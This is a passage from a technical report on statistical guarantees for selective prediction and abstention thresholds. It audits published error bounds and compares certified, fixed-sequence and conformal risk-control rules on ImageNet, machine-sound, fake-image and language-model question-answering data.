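The paper's best-known claim is a top-5 error of 2% on ImageNet, guaranteed with probability 99.9%, at almost 60% coverage. In this result, the system used ResNet-50, answered about 14,845 validation images and got about 269 wrong. With 15 steps, the upper bound on the error is about 2.27%. The printed bound of 2.00% corresponds to about 95% confidence for a single fixed threshold. For VGG-16 on the same task, the bound is about 2.3% and the confidence is about 94%.

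The other rows have the same problem. The recomputed bound is above the target in all 38, so none of these thresholds has the 99.9% guarantee reported in the tables. The relative gap is largest for the 2% target on CIFAR-100, where the system made 12 errors in about 1,005 answers and the valid bound is about 3.1%.

A numerical fault probably explains this. The binomial equation has no simple solution for B, so software usually finds it by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer. If the interval starts between the measured risk r and 1, and the search always keeps the lower half, its midpoints are r + (1 − r)/2, r + (1 − r)/4 and so on. Each of the 38 printed bounds equals one of these midpoints to within rounding, so the search seems to have stopped in the wrong place. The bound in the CIFAR-10 row, for example, is the ninth midpoint, 0.79% plus 99.21% divided by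 512.

The ImageNet validation risks suggest the same thing. The two networks have identical risks at 11 of the 13 targets, although ResNet-50 answered more images each time. A real binomial bound leaves a smaller margin when there are more answers, so it should have allowed ResNet-50 a slightly higher validation risk.

The code that Geifman and El-Yaniv released solves the equation precisely enough and divides δ by the right number of steps. With 31 errors in 3,911 answers, it should return about 1.48%, so it would not reproduce the printed tables. The abstract of the conference version of *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* repeats the 2% claim. Geifman's slides, *Uncertainty Estimation and its Applications in Deep Neural Networks*, which list papers from 2019, restate the guarantee and its proof without mentioning a correction.

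The error affects the published numbers but not the binomial bound. A correct calculation gives stricter thresholds and lower coverage. Interpolating between the rows for ResNet-50 suggests that a threshold with a valid 2% error guarantee would have covered roughly 55% of ImageNet images instead of 59%.

### Does the union bound cover the search?

Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof sketch has a separate weakness. It adds up the failure probabilities of only the k thresholds tested in one run of the binary search. The binomial bound applies to a threshold chosen without looking at the labels, but the search picks its second threshold based on whether the first one passed, which depends on the labels. With a different validation sample, the search could have tested almost any of the m candidates, so adding up the probabilities for those k thresholds is not enough.

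The guarantee can be restored if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance and the true risk crosses the target only once, so that every threshold stricter than some point meets the target and every looser one misses it.

Imagine a search that knew the true risks. It would accept every good threshold and reject every bad one, so its path of at most k thresholds would not depend on the labels. The real search can leave this path in two ways:

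- It may reject a good threshold. From then on, it tries only stricter ones, which are all good, so it loses coverage but never exceeds the target.
- It may accept a bad threshold. At most k thresholds on the path could cause this, each with probability at most δ/k, so the total probability is at most δ.

If the true risk crosses the target several times, this argument fails, and the safe choice is to divide δ among all m candidates. The bound grows slowly as δ shrinks. For the CIFAR-10 row, dividing by 5,000 instead of 13 raises the bound from about 1.5% to about 1.8%.

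The algorithm also takes its thresholds from the validation scores. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, proves that the binomial bound remains valid for such thresholds if the scores have no ties, the candidate ranks are fixed in advance, and the rule counts only examples strictly above the threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv also count the example at the threshold. The bound still holds if examples at the threshold are at least as likely to be wrong as those above it, which is true for any sensible confidence score. Otherwise, the bound can be too low, by at most the effect of one example.

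A rule without a proof may still work in practice. Balaji simulated a rule that uses the validation data to choose where a sequence of tests starts. With δ = 10%, its threshold missed the error target in 3% to 8% of draws, depending on the setting.

### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. Their method, Learn then Test, works for many kinds of error rate, including selective risk:

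1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the validation data.
2. For each candidate, state the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds the target r.
3. Compute a p-value, which for selective risk is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors among n answers if the true risk were exactly r.
4. Reject hypotheses with a procedure that keeps the probability of even one false rejection at or below δ.
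5. Choose any threshold whose hypothesis was rejected, usually the one with the highest coverage.

The p-value and the exact binomial bound come from the same calculation, so the p-value is at most δ if and only if the upper bound is at most r. For the CIFAR-10 row, the p-value for a 1% target is about 0.11, while a tolerance of 0.001 over 13 tests requires a p-value below 0.00008.

The simplest procedure for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with δ divided by the number of candidates. The user can then choose among the passing thresholds after seeing all the errors. *ShiftGuard* extends the correction to cover several confidence scores and validation set sizes, so all its bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%.

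The correction is often stricter than necessary, because the model answers nearly the same examples at neighbouring thresholds, so these thresholds tend to pass or fail together. Fixed-sequence testing takes advantage of this. It tests each threshold at the full δ, in an order chosen beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure.

δ doesn't need to be divided among the tests, because any false acceptance must begin with the first bad threshold in the order. Suppose the first six thresholds truly meet the target and the seventh doesn't. The procedure can't accept any bad threshold without first accepting the seventh. The seventh threshold's place in the order doesn't depend on the validation data, so the probability of accepting it is at most δ. This guarantee holds however the risk rises and falls at later thresholds, so it doesn't need the single-crossing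 assumption.

A third option is to choose one threshold on separate data and test only that one. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a version of this method for a system that checks mathematical answers with a proof checker. The method needs no correction for multiple tests, but it splits the labelled data and allows only one attempt. A threshold that only just met the target on the first set would usually fail the test on the second, so it makes sense to aim for a lower risk on the first.

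### The ImageNet experiment

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet with a residual network. They used 5,000 validation images to choose the threshold and 45,000 other images to test it, with a target error rate of 15% and δ = 0.1. The candidate thresholds were the 1,001 confidence values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, excluding those that fewer than 25 validation images passed. They repeated the experiment on 100 random splits.

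The choice of procedure affects how far below the target the measured risk must be. Suppose the system answers about 3,900 of the 5,000 images, close to what ResNet-50 answered at this target in the earlier experiment. A fixed-sequence test passes if the measured risk is about 14.2% or lower. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 candidates, the measured risk must be about 12.9% or lower, so the system must abstain more often.

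They plotted the distribution of the 100 achieved risks but didn't report a violation rate. In theory, the true risk should exceed 15% in at most about 10 of 100 splits. With about 35,000 answered test images, the standard error of the achieved risk is only 0.2 percentage points, so test noise affects the result much less than in the CIFAR experiments.

In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, a more elaborate version of the method controlled two error rates at once. Over 1,000 random splits with δ = 10%, it missed a target about 10% of the time. A certified rule that uses its tolerance efficiently should miss about this often. A user who wants fewer misses has to choose a smaller δ and accept lower coverage.

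### Where a fixed sequence starts

Fixed-sequence testing can stop too early because it starts with the strictest thresholds, where the model answers very few examples. If there are too few, a threshold fails the test even when every answer is correct, and the procedure stops before it reaches a looser threshold that would have passed.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) studies when a system can safely suppress alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest threshold suppressed no alarms, so the upper bound on its risk was 100%. An earlier version of the system used fixed-sequence testing and certified none of its 45 combinations of data split and risk budget.

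The ImageNet experiment avoided this by leaving out thresholds at which the model answers fewer than 25 images. With a 15% target and δ = 0.1, a threshold with 25 answered images can pass with at most one error.

Another remedy is to start at several places along the order and divide δ among them. The starts must be fixed independently of the validation data. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest about 20 starts, and *I-CALM* (2026) applies the same idea to abstention in language models.

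Balaji instead uses the training data to set the thresholds and choose a single starting threshold that enough examples are likely to pass. He tested this on language models that solve grade-school math problems, with only 67 to 158 validation problems per model. The target was three quarters of each model's ordinary error rate. Average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% for a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 candidates, and at least one threshold passed in 28% of validation draws, compared with 10% for Bonferroni.

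### When a certified rule rarely finds a threshold

Those low shares matter because the tolerance δ limits failures among all validation draws, including those in which no threshold passes. In those draws the system abstains on everything, which counts as a success under the theory because there are no wrong answers. People only deploy systems that answer something, so they care about the failure rate among the draws in which a threshold passed.

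Balaji shows that if a threshold passes in a share P of draws, the guarantee only limits the failure rate among those draws to δ/P. With δ = 10% and P = 28%, this limit is 36%. If P is 10% or less, every chosen threshold could miss the target without violating the guarantee.

Balaji ran simulations where the true risk was known, using a Bonferroni correction and δ = 10%. In one setting, a threshold passed in 56% of draws, and 0.3% of these thresholds missed the target. In another, with a weaker confidence score and a stricter target, a threshold passed in only 0.5% of draws, and 52% of these missed. Across all draws in the second setting, the failure rate was about 0.3%, far below the 10% tolerance. Most misses were small, with true risk typically 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms.

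## Machine sounds and fake images: small validation sets and unseen groups

A certified rule's safety margin reduces coverage, especially when the validation set is small. In June 2026, Zhou and Wang published an audit that measured this loss on validation sets of a few hundred examples and compared it with the failures of the uncertified rule. They also tested the same rules on kinds of data absent from the validation set, where no certificate applies.

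### The detectors and the data

The systems in the audit are detectors that give each input a risk score. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system passes a sound as normal or an image as real. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the input to a person. An error is therefore an anomalous sound passed as normal or a fake image passed as real. The system never labels anything anomalous or fake, so its coverage can't go far beyond the share of inputs that are normal or real. If half the inputs are anomalous or fake, even a perfect detector can answer only 52.6% of all inputs at a 5% error target.

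Most of the detailed results come from synthetic scores. An input is bad with probability 10%, 30% or 50%. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for good inputs and 1.5 for bad ones. Zhou and Wang ran 100 trials for each setting, each with 200 validation points and 5,000 test points.

The machine sounds are recordings of seven types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and valves, from DCASE, a yearly sound analysis contest. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2023 Challenge Task 2* (2023) lists 100 normal and 100 anomalous test clips for each type. Zhou and Wang scored the clips in four simple ways, using features from a pretrained audio model. The images come from *GenImage* (2023), a benchmark of more than a million pictures for detecting AI-generated images. The audit used 800 real images and 100 fakes from each of seven generators, scored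 by a detector built on VGG, the older type of network from the CIFAR experiments. For both the sounds and the images, the audit made 50 random half-and-half splits.

These detectors are weak. The AUC, a common measure of a score's quality, is the probability that a random bad input gets a higher risk score than a random good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The image detector reached 0.835, and the four sound scores reached only 0.60 to 0.65.

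### Why the uncertified rule misses about half the time or more

The table shows the synthetic results as percentages. The last three columns give the coverage of certified rules with a tolerance of δ = 10%.

| Bad inputs | Target risk | Uncertified coverage | Uncertified violation rate | Hoeffding coverage | Clopper–Pearson coverage | Betting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 84.7 | 49 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
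| 10 | 10 | 98.2 | 9 | 0 | 54.5 | 49.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 99.4 | 0 | 76.2 | 98.7 | 96.9 |
| 30 | 5 | 40.1 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 59.0 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 83.1 | 59 | 0 | 48.1 | 43.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 16.8 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 26.8 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 20 | 45.4 | 54 | 0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The uncertified rule exceeded its 5% error target in 49% to 73% of trials. A rate near one half is expected because the chosen threshold's validation error is at the limit. The rate can go well above that because the rule searches for the widest coverage.

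With these synthetic scores, the true risk rises steadily as the threshold loosens, so every threshold past the point where the risk crosses the target is too loose. The uncertified rule picks the loosest threshold that passes on the validation set, so it misses the target whenever any of the too-loose thresholds passes by luck. The first of them has a true risk barely above the target and passes about half the time, and each of the others adds another chance of a miss.

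In the setting with 30% bad inputs and a 5% target, the true risk reaches 5% at about 35% coverage and is only 6% at 40% coverage. At 40% coverage, the system answers about 80 validation examples, and the threshold passes if at most four of the answers are wrong. With a true risk of 6%, this happens in about 47% of draws. The rule tends to select thresholds that pass by chance in this way because they allow more coverage. The system answered 40.1% of inputs on average, about five points more than the target allows.

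Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that choosing the candidate that looks best, such as the most successful of several treatments, biases its measured performance upwards. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) earlier described the same problem for classification thresholds chosen on limited data.

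Adding a confidence bound to each threshold doesn't remove the bias if the bound doesn't account for the search over thresholds. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, tested this by selecting cancer patients with at most a 10% risk of an adverse event. They computed an upper bound at each of 200 thresholds, each with a 10% chance of being too low, and took the loosest threshold that passed. In the worst case, the chances of failure add up across thresholds, so 200 of them leave no guarantee. In simulations based on the records of 7,000 lung cancer patients, the true risk exceeded the target in up to about 19% of cases. This is far below the worst case because neighbouring thresholds select nearly the same patients, but it is almost twice the permitted 10%. The rate stayed within 10% when they used fixed-sequence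 testing or bounds that hold for all thresholds at once.

The violation rates of 9% and 0% in the table come from settings where the target is easy to meet. If only 10% of inputs are bad, a system that passes everything has a true risk of 10%, so no threshold can have a true risk above a 20% target. With a 10% target, the loosest threshold the rule can choose is the highest score in the validation set. That threshold still excludes about one test input in 200, and most of the excluded inputs are bad, so the true risk falls to about 9.6%. The 9% of trials that missed the target did so only because of noise in the test set.

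On the real data, the uncertified rule missed its target in 20% to 68% of random splits for machine sounds and in 34% to 52% for images. These rates are a rougher guide to the true risk. The 68% comes from a 20% error target at which the system answered only about 3% of the clips, or about 23 of 700. An error rate measured on so few answers has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

### Three upper bounds

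Zhou and Wang compared three certified rules that differ only in their upper bound. All three apply a Bonferroni correction for the search over candidate thresholds. With 200 candidates and a tolerance of 10%, each bound may fail with probability δ′ = 0.1/200 = 0.0005.

Hoeffding's bound is the simplest. If the system answers k validation examples, the bound on the true risk is

measured risk + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2k) )

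The margin depends only on the number of answers, so it is as wide for a system that is nearly always right as for one that is right half the time, even though the measured risk of the more accurate system varies much less by chance. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which Geifman and El-Yaniv used for ImageNet, avoids this unnecessary width because it uses the exact binomial distribution of the errors.

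The third bound comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. To test whether the true risk could be as high as some value R, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each answered example in turn that errors are rarer than R. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 − ν(x − R)

where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and ν is the stake, between 0 and 1, which may depend only on earlier examples. If the true risk is R or higher, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 1/δ′ units is at most δ′. A gambler who does get that far has therefore given strong evidence that the risk is below R. The upper bound is the lowest R that this game rules out.

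With δ′ = 0.0005, the gambler has to reach 2,000 units. If R is 10% and the stake is as large as allowed, each right answer increases the wealth by 10% and each error reduces it by 90%, so the gambler needs 80 right answers in a row. The examples must come in an order that doesn't depend on their scores. If the most confident answers came first, most errors would come late, and the gambler could win early even when the overall risk was high. Zhou and Wang therefore shuffle the answered examples before the betting starts.

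They also compared the bounds on a single fixed threshold, with 200 answers, a true risk of 10% and 95% confidence. The average upper bound was 18.7% for Hoeffding, 15.6% for betting and 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson. When every answer is either right or wrong, Clopper–Pearson is exact and betting has no advantage. The betting bound also works when errors vary in size, as with partial credit in VQA v2, where Clopper–Pearson's binomial formula doesn't apply.

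### The smallest sample that can certify a target

A short calculation explains most of the zeros in the table. The best possible case is that the system answers k validation examples without a single error. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then 1 − δ′^(1/k), which is within a target r if

k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − r))

For Hoeffding, the measured risk is zero and only the margin remains, which gives

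k ≥ ln(1/δ′) / (2r²)

With δ′ = 0.0005, ln(1/δ′) is about 7.6, and the minimum numbers of error-free answers are:

| Target risk | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 149 | 1,520 |
| 10% | 73 | 380 |
| 20% | 35 | 95 |

Halving a small error target roughly doubles the number of validation points needed with the Clopper–Pearson bound but quadruples it with Hoeffding's bound. With 200 validation points, Hoeffding's bound can't certify a target of 10% or less, even for a perfect detector.

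Clopper–Pearson can, but 200 validation points are still too few for a 5% target when 30% or half of them are bad, even with a perfect detector. With half bad, a perfect detector would pass about 100 good points before the first error. With 30% bad, it would pass about 140, which is still slightly too few. At a 10% target, the quality of the score matters more. With 30% bad inputs, the 73 validation points with the lowest scores contain about four errors on average, but certifying a threshold there requires none.

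Certifying the threshold can greatly reduce coverage, even for a system that meets its target. With 10% bad inputs and a 10% target, the system could have passed nearly everything. But a Clopper–Pearson bound certifies a threshold that passes all 200 validation points only if at most seven of them are errors, a measured risk of 3.5%, and about 20 errors are likely. The certified rule's average coverage was 54.5%, compared with 98.2% for the uncertified rule.

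The certified rules had no violations in 2,700 synthetic runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because average coverage was zero in 15 of the 27 combinations of rule and setting, so the system answered nothing and couldn't make an error. The remaining combinations also missed their error targets far less often than the permitted 10%, which Angelopoulos and colleagues note is typical of the Bonferroni correction.

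A less strict correction, fixed-sequence testing, would have required fewer validation examples because it uses the full tolerance for each test. For a 10% target, it lowers the Clopper–Pearson minimum from 73 error-free answers to 22. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, studied systems that decide whether to reuse a stored response to a user's request. For a 10% target, Hoeffding's bound needed about 350 validation examples with a correction for 100 thresholds and about 120 with fixed-sequence testing. Basu counts wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those the system passes on, so this target is easier to meet than a selective risk of 10%.

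On random splits of the real images, the Clopper–Pearson rule reached 10.3% coverage at a 20% error target and 72.0% at a 40% target. On the machine sounds, all the certified rules abstained almost everywhere at targets up to 20%. With 700 validation clips, certifying a 20% target requires at least 40 error-free answers, and the scores were too weak to rank that many normal clips ahead of the first anomaly. Zhou and Wang call this an honest negative result and write that with weak detectors "there is nothing to certify".

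### When whole groups are missing from the validation set

All the results so far come from exchangeable data. To test what happens without exchangeability, Zhou and Wang generated scores for six synthetic groups that differed in their share of bad inputs (5% to 45%), how well the score separated good inputs from bad, and the general level of the scores. In one version of the experiment, the validation and test data both included all six groups. In the other, three groups supplied the validation data and the other three the test data. The table gives the violation rates over 100 trials, with results for a remedy discussed below in the last column.

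| Rule | Target risk | Random splits | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Uncertified | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

The rules were the same in both versions, so the missing groups caused the difference. For Clopper–Pearson, the 95% confidence intervals are 19% to 37% at a 10% target and 21% to 40% at a 20% target, both above the 10% tolerance. The 11% at the strictest target could be due to chance. Coverage at the 10% target only fell from 64% to 62%, so someone monitoring only the abstention rate would have had no warning.

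The uncertified rule missed its error target equally often in both versions. The unseen groups are harder than the validation groups in some trials and easier in others, so a rule with no margin still misses about half the time. Its misses were probably larger with unseen groups, but a violation rate doesn't measure their size.

A certificate from pooled data covers only the average error over the validation groups, so low error on easy groups can hide high error on a hard one. As with the MRI scans of infants and adults, that average no longer applies if the test data come mostly from the harder group. Here, the validation set contains no examples from the test groups.

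The image results depended heavily on which groups were missing. The detector's AUC was 0.980 for fakes from the generator GLIDE but only 0.690 for those from VQDM. Zhou and Wang also looked at each generator separately at the Clopper–Pearson threshold for a 20% target. Fakes made up 0% to 2% of the accepted images for BigGAN and GLIDE, and 23% to 30% for Midjourney and VQDM.

They then held out three of the seven generators at a time. The Clopper–Pearson rule never missed a 20% target when the test set contained at most one of VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which they identify as the three hardest. It missed in 21% of runs with two of these and in every run with all three. The last figure probably comes from very few runs. Only one of the 35 possible sets of three generators contains all three hard ones, so 100 random runs should include about three such cases.

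Averaged over all 35 choices, these rates give a violation rate of about 10%, which happens to equal the tolerance. In a separate set of 50 runs, the observed rate was 6%. These averages don't show that the certificate holds for every set of unseen generators. A newspaper that checks photographs faces one particular set, and for some sets the target is missed nearly every time.

Valves caused almost all the failures on the machine sounds. The detector could barely tell faulty valves from working ones (AUC 0.545). At a 40% error target, the Clopper–Pearson rule missed its target in 63% of the runs with valves in the test set and in none of the others. Over all grouped runs, it missed in 18% to 26% on three of the four scores, compared with at most 2% under random splits. The target had to be this loose because the certified rules abstained on almost every clip at stricter ones. A 40% target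 has little practical value, since a system that passed every clip would be wrong only 50% of the time, but it makes the failure visible.

### How many groups a guarantee needs

More clips from the same machines would not solve this problem. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, explain that an observation from a new group is not exchangeable with a set of many observations from the old groups. The groups themselves may be exchangeable if they are all drawn from one larger population, such as all types of industrial machine. The number of groups then limits what can be guaranteed. One of their methods takes a single observation from each group and needs at least 19 groups to give a useful 90% prediction interval. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, develop this two-level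 form of exchangeability further, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends it to cases where a few observations from the new group are available. These methods produce prediction sets, but abstention thresholds face the same difficulty.

A similar problem arises when the groups are small and numerous. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, studied a system in which the language model Claude Sonnet 5 reads fields such as prices from shop receipts. Errors cluster on particular receipts, so the fields carried only about as much information as half as many independent fields would. At a 10% error target, a certified rule that treated fields as independent accepted 17.1% of them. A rule that treated each receipt as one unit accepted 6.0%, although it controls a slightly different quantity, the average error rate per receipt.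 Gurram calls the second result "honestly near-vacuous today" but notes that only the second rule's assumptions match how the data arise.

### Using the strictest group's threshold

Zhou and Wang tested a simple way to keep low error in easy groups from offsetting high error in hard ones. They chose a certified threshold for each validation group, dividing the tolerance among the groups, and then used the strictest threshold for all new data.

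On the synthetic groups, the remedy cut the Clopper–Pearson violation rate at a 10% target from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. At a 20% target, coverage fell from 90% to 28%, and the rule still missed the target in 7% of trials. With unseen image generators, the remedy removed every violation by the Clopper–Pearson and betting rules, but coverage at a 40% target fell from 70% to 3%.

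The minimum sample size explains most of this loss. Each synthetic group supplied 200 validation points. With three groups, the correction for the search is the same whether the groups are pooled or separate, so a 10% target requires at least 83 error-free answers either way. The pooled rule can draw these from all 600 points, but the remedy needs 83 from the 200 points in each group. In a group where 45% of inputs are bad, the score would have to rank 83 of about 110 good inputs ahead of the first bad one. If any group fails, the system abstains on everything.

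Basu found the same limit when trying to certify each type of request separately. On a dataset with eight types, only the largest, with 167 validation examples, had a threshold guaranteed to meet a 10% target. The other seven had between 32 and 78 examples each.

The remedy gives no guarantee for a new group. If the old and new groups are exchangeable and there are three validation groups, a fourth has a one in four chance of being the hardest, in which case even the strictest threshold may be too loose for it. Reducing that chance to 10% would take nine validation groups. The remedy must also be combined with a bound. When Zhou and Wang applied it to the uncertified rule, the rule still missed its error target in 20% to 23% of trials.

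### Weak detectors and new generators

Zhou and Wang deliberately used simple detectors, so their coverage figures are a poor guide to what a good detector could achieve. *PGC* (2026) describes an image detector trained on fakes from only one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, that reached an average accuracy of 98.3% across the eight test sets of GenImage. With such a detector, certified rules could allow far more answers, and the gaps between those older generators would be much smaller.

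However, detectors can be less accurate on newer generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) used a fixed threshold to test detectors on 33 generators absent from their training data. FOX, one of the strongest detectors, was right on 99.8% of images in the test for Stable Diffusion 1.3 but only 76.3% in the test for GPT-Image-2. A threshold chosen on the older generators would probably let through too many errors on the newer one.

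The audit covers only two real tasks with seven groups each, so its violation rates for unseen groups do not estimate the rates for other systems. The situation it tests is common, though. The DCASE organisers evaluate contestants on machine types absent from the development data, because companies often need to monitor a new machine before they have recordings of similar ones. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) keeps this requirement.

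## Language-model question answering: holding the error rate on average

A certified rule guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the deployed threshold meets its target. On small validation sets, this guarantee can eliminate nearly all the coverage. Several recent papers on language-model question answering instead aim for a selective risk that meets the target on average over random draws of both the validation set and the test questions, in the hope of answering more questions.

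### What the average covers

Suppose the target is 5%, and a rule picks a threshold with a true risk of 3% on half of all validation sets and 7% on the other half, with the same coverage each time. The rule meets the target exactly on average, but it doesn't satisfy a high-probability guarantee with a tolerance of 10%, because half of its thresholds miss the target and the guarantee allows at most 10% to do so.

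The average is a ratio of two probabilities:

average selective risk = P(the system answers and is wrong) / P(the system answers)

Both probabilities account for the randomness of the validation set as well as that of the new question, so thresholds with higher coverage get more weight. Suppose one validation set leads to 10% coverage with no errors, and an equally likely one leads to 50% coverage with an 8% error rate. The mean of the two error rates is 4%, but the average selective risk is (0 + 4)/(10 + 50), or 6.7%.

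Validation sets on which no threshold qualifies add nothing to either probability. In this respect the average guarantee is stricter than a certified rule's, under which abstaining on every question counts as a success.

Some work on language models keeps the high-probability guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove it for K thresholds fixed in advance, with the tolerance δ divided among them. Their printed algorithm instead tries every score in the validation set as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, so the proof doesn't cover it.

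### Losses that move in one direction

The usual method for guaranteeing an error rate on average is conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four others published in 2024. It requires each example to have a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. One such loss is 1 if the system answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. The average of this loss is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the system abstains.

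Write α for the target, as this literature does. With n validation examples, the method picks the loosest threshold at which

(total loss on the validation set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the largest possible loss on the next question. With 999 validation examples and a 5% target, the rule allows up to 49 wrong answers. A Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 10% would allow about 40, even for a single threshold fixed in advance.

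Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a short proof that the expected loss on the next question is at most α:

1. Imagine knowing the next question's loss too, and take the loosest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This reference threshold treats the n + 1 examples alike, so by exchangeability the next question's expected loss there is at most α.
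2. The real rule has already set aside 1 for the next question. Its threshold would therefore pass the test on all n + 1 examples, which makes it at least as strict as the reference threshold.
3. A stricter threshold never raises any example's loss, so the expected loss at the real threshold is at most α as well.

### Why selective risk moves both ways

Selective risk is the error rate among answered questions only, so it isn't an average over all examples. It can be converted into one by assigning a loss of 1 − α to each accepted error, −α to each accepted correct answer, and 0 to each abstention. The table applies this to the ten invented examples from the start of the report, with a target of α = 20%.

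| Rank | Answer | Change in loss | Running loss | Running error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0% |
| 2 | right | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0% |
| 3 | right | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | +0.8 | +0.2 | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | −0.2 | 0.0 | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | −0.2 | −0.4 | 14.3% |
| 8 | wrong | +0.8 | +0.4 | 25.0% |
| 9 | right | −0.2 | +0.2 | 22.2% |
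| 10 | wrong | +0.8 | +1.0 | 30.0% |

The running loss is zero or less exactly when the running error rate is within the target. Each correct answer lowers the loss and each wrong one raises it. Tightening the threshold from rank 8 to rank 7 removes a wrong answer and lowers the loss, but tightening it further to rank 5 removes two correct answers and raises the loss again. Step 3 of the proof fails because tightening the threshold can raise the loss.

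*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) avoids this problem by returning a set of possible answers for each accepted input and controlling how often the right answer is missing from the set. It sets the abstention threshold by coverage alone, without labels. Enlarging the sets can only make the right answer less likely to be missing, so conformal risk control applies. The method doesn't limit the error rate of a system that has to give one answer.

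*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* keeps the single answer and accepts a threshold only if every stricter candidate also passes. The guarantee holds only in the limit of ever larger validation sets. The rule also requires a small safety margin, which at a 15% target cannot be met with fewer than six accepted answers, so the candidates must exclude the very strictest thresholds. At that target, the average error rate was 14.3% on CoQA (conversational questions) and 13.8% on MedMCQA (medical multiple-choice questions). Coverage was 46.2% on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA, 6.1 and 7.4 points higher than with a Hoeffding bound.

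### A small excess at low coverage

The new loss has a simple relation to selective risk. Its expected value per question is the probability of an accepted error minus α times the coverage. Dividing by the coverage gives

selective risk = α + expected loss / coverage

The target therefore holds exactly when the expected loss is zero or negative. If the loss is slightly positive, its effect on the selective risk depends on the coverage. An expected loss of 0.001 means one error too many for every 1,000 questions asked. That extra error raises the selective risk by 0.11 percentage points at 90% coverage, where the model answers 900 of the questions, and by 5 points at 2% coverage, where it answers only 20.

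Approximate guarantees on the loss are much weaker than they look, because any excess is divided by coverage when converted to selective risk. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) studied losses that can rise or fall as the threshold changes. With m candidate thresholds and n independent examples, they show that the expected loss can exceed its limit by an amount of order √(log m / n), and they construct distributions on which it does. For 100 candidates, their bound on the excess is 0.056 with 1,000 examples and 0.018 with 10,000. At 25% coverage, an excess of 0.018 in the loss would put the selective risk seven percentage points above its target.

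### A counterexample to Linear Expectation Constraints

*LEC*, short for Linear Expectation Constraints, appeared to remove the excess. Its rule is to use the loosest threshold at which the running loss is −1 or less. On the ten examples above, the running loss never gets below −0.6, so the system abstains on everything. Five correct answers in a row at the top of the list would be enough for it to answer some questions at a 20% target, and twenty would be enough at a 5% target. According to the published theorem, the average selective risk is at most α whenever the data are exchangeable.

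The experiments in *LEC* seemed to support this. Over 500 random splits of CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, OpenChat-3.5 had an average error rate of 4.97% at a 5% target. On TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with free-form answers, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 9.87% at a 10% target, and the system returned 60% of the model's correct answers. With a rule based on the Clopper–Pearson bound, the average error rate was 8.78%, and the system returned 52% of the correct answers.

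Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped develop the method, show in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that the theorem is false. They trace the mistake to a step in the proof that replaces the expected loss on a new question with the average loss over the new question and the validation examples, all at the chosen threshold. But the rule chose that threshold for its low validation loss, without using the new question. The proof also assumes a running loss of −1 or less on every validation set, although the loss is zero whenever the system abstains on everything.

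Their counterexample uses independent questions whose uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a low score means a confident answer. Whether an answer is right depends only on which of four bands its score falls in. The target error rate is 20%.

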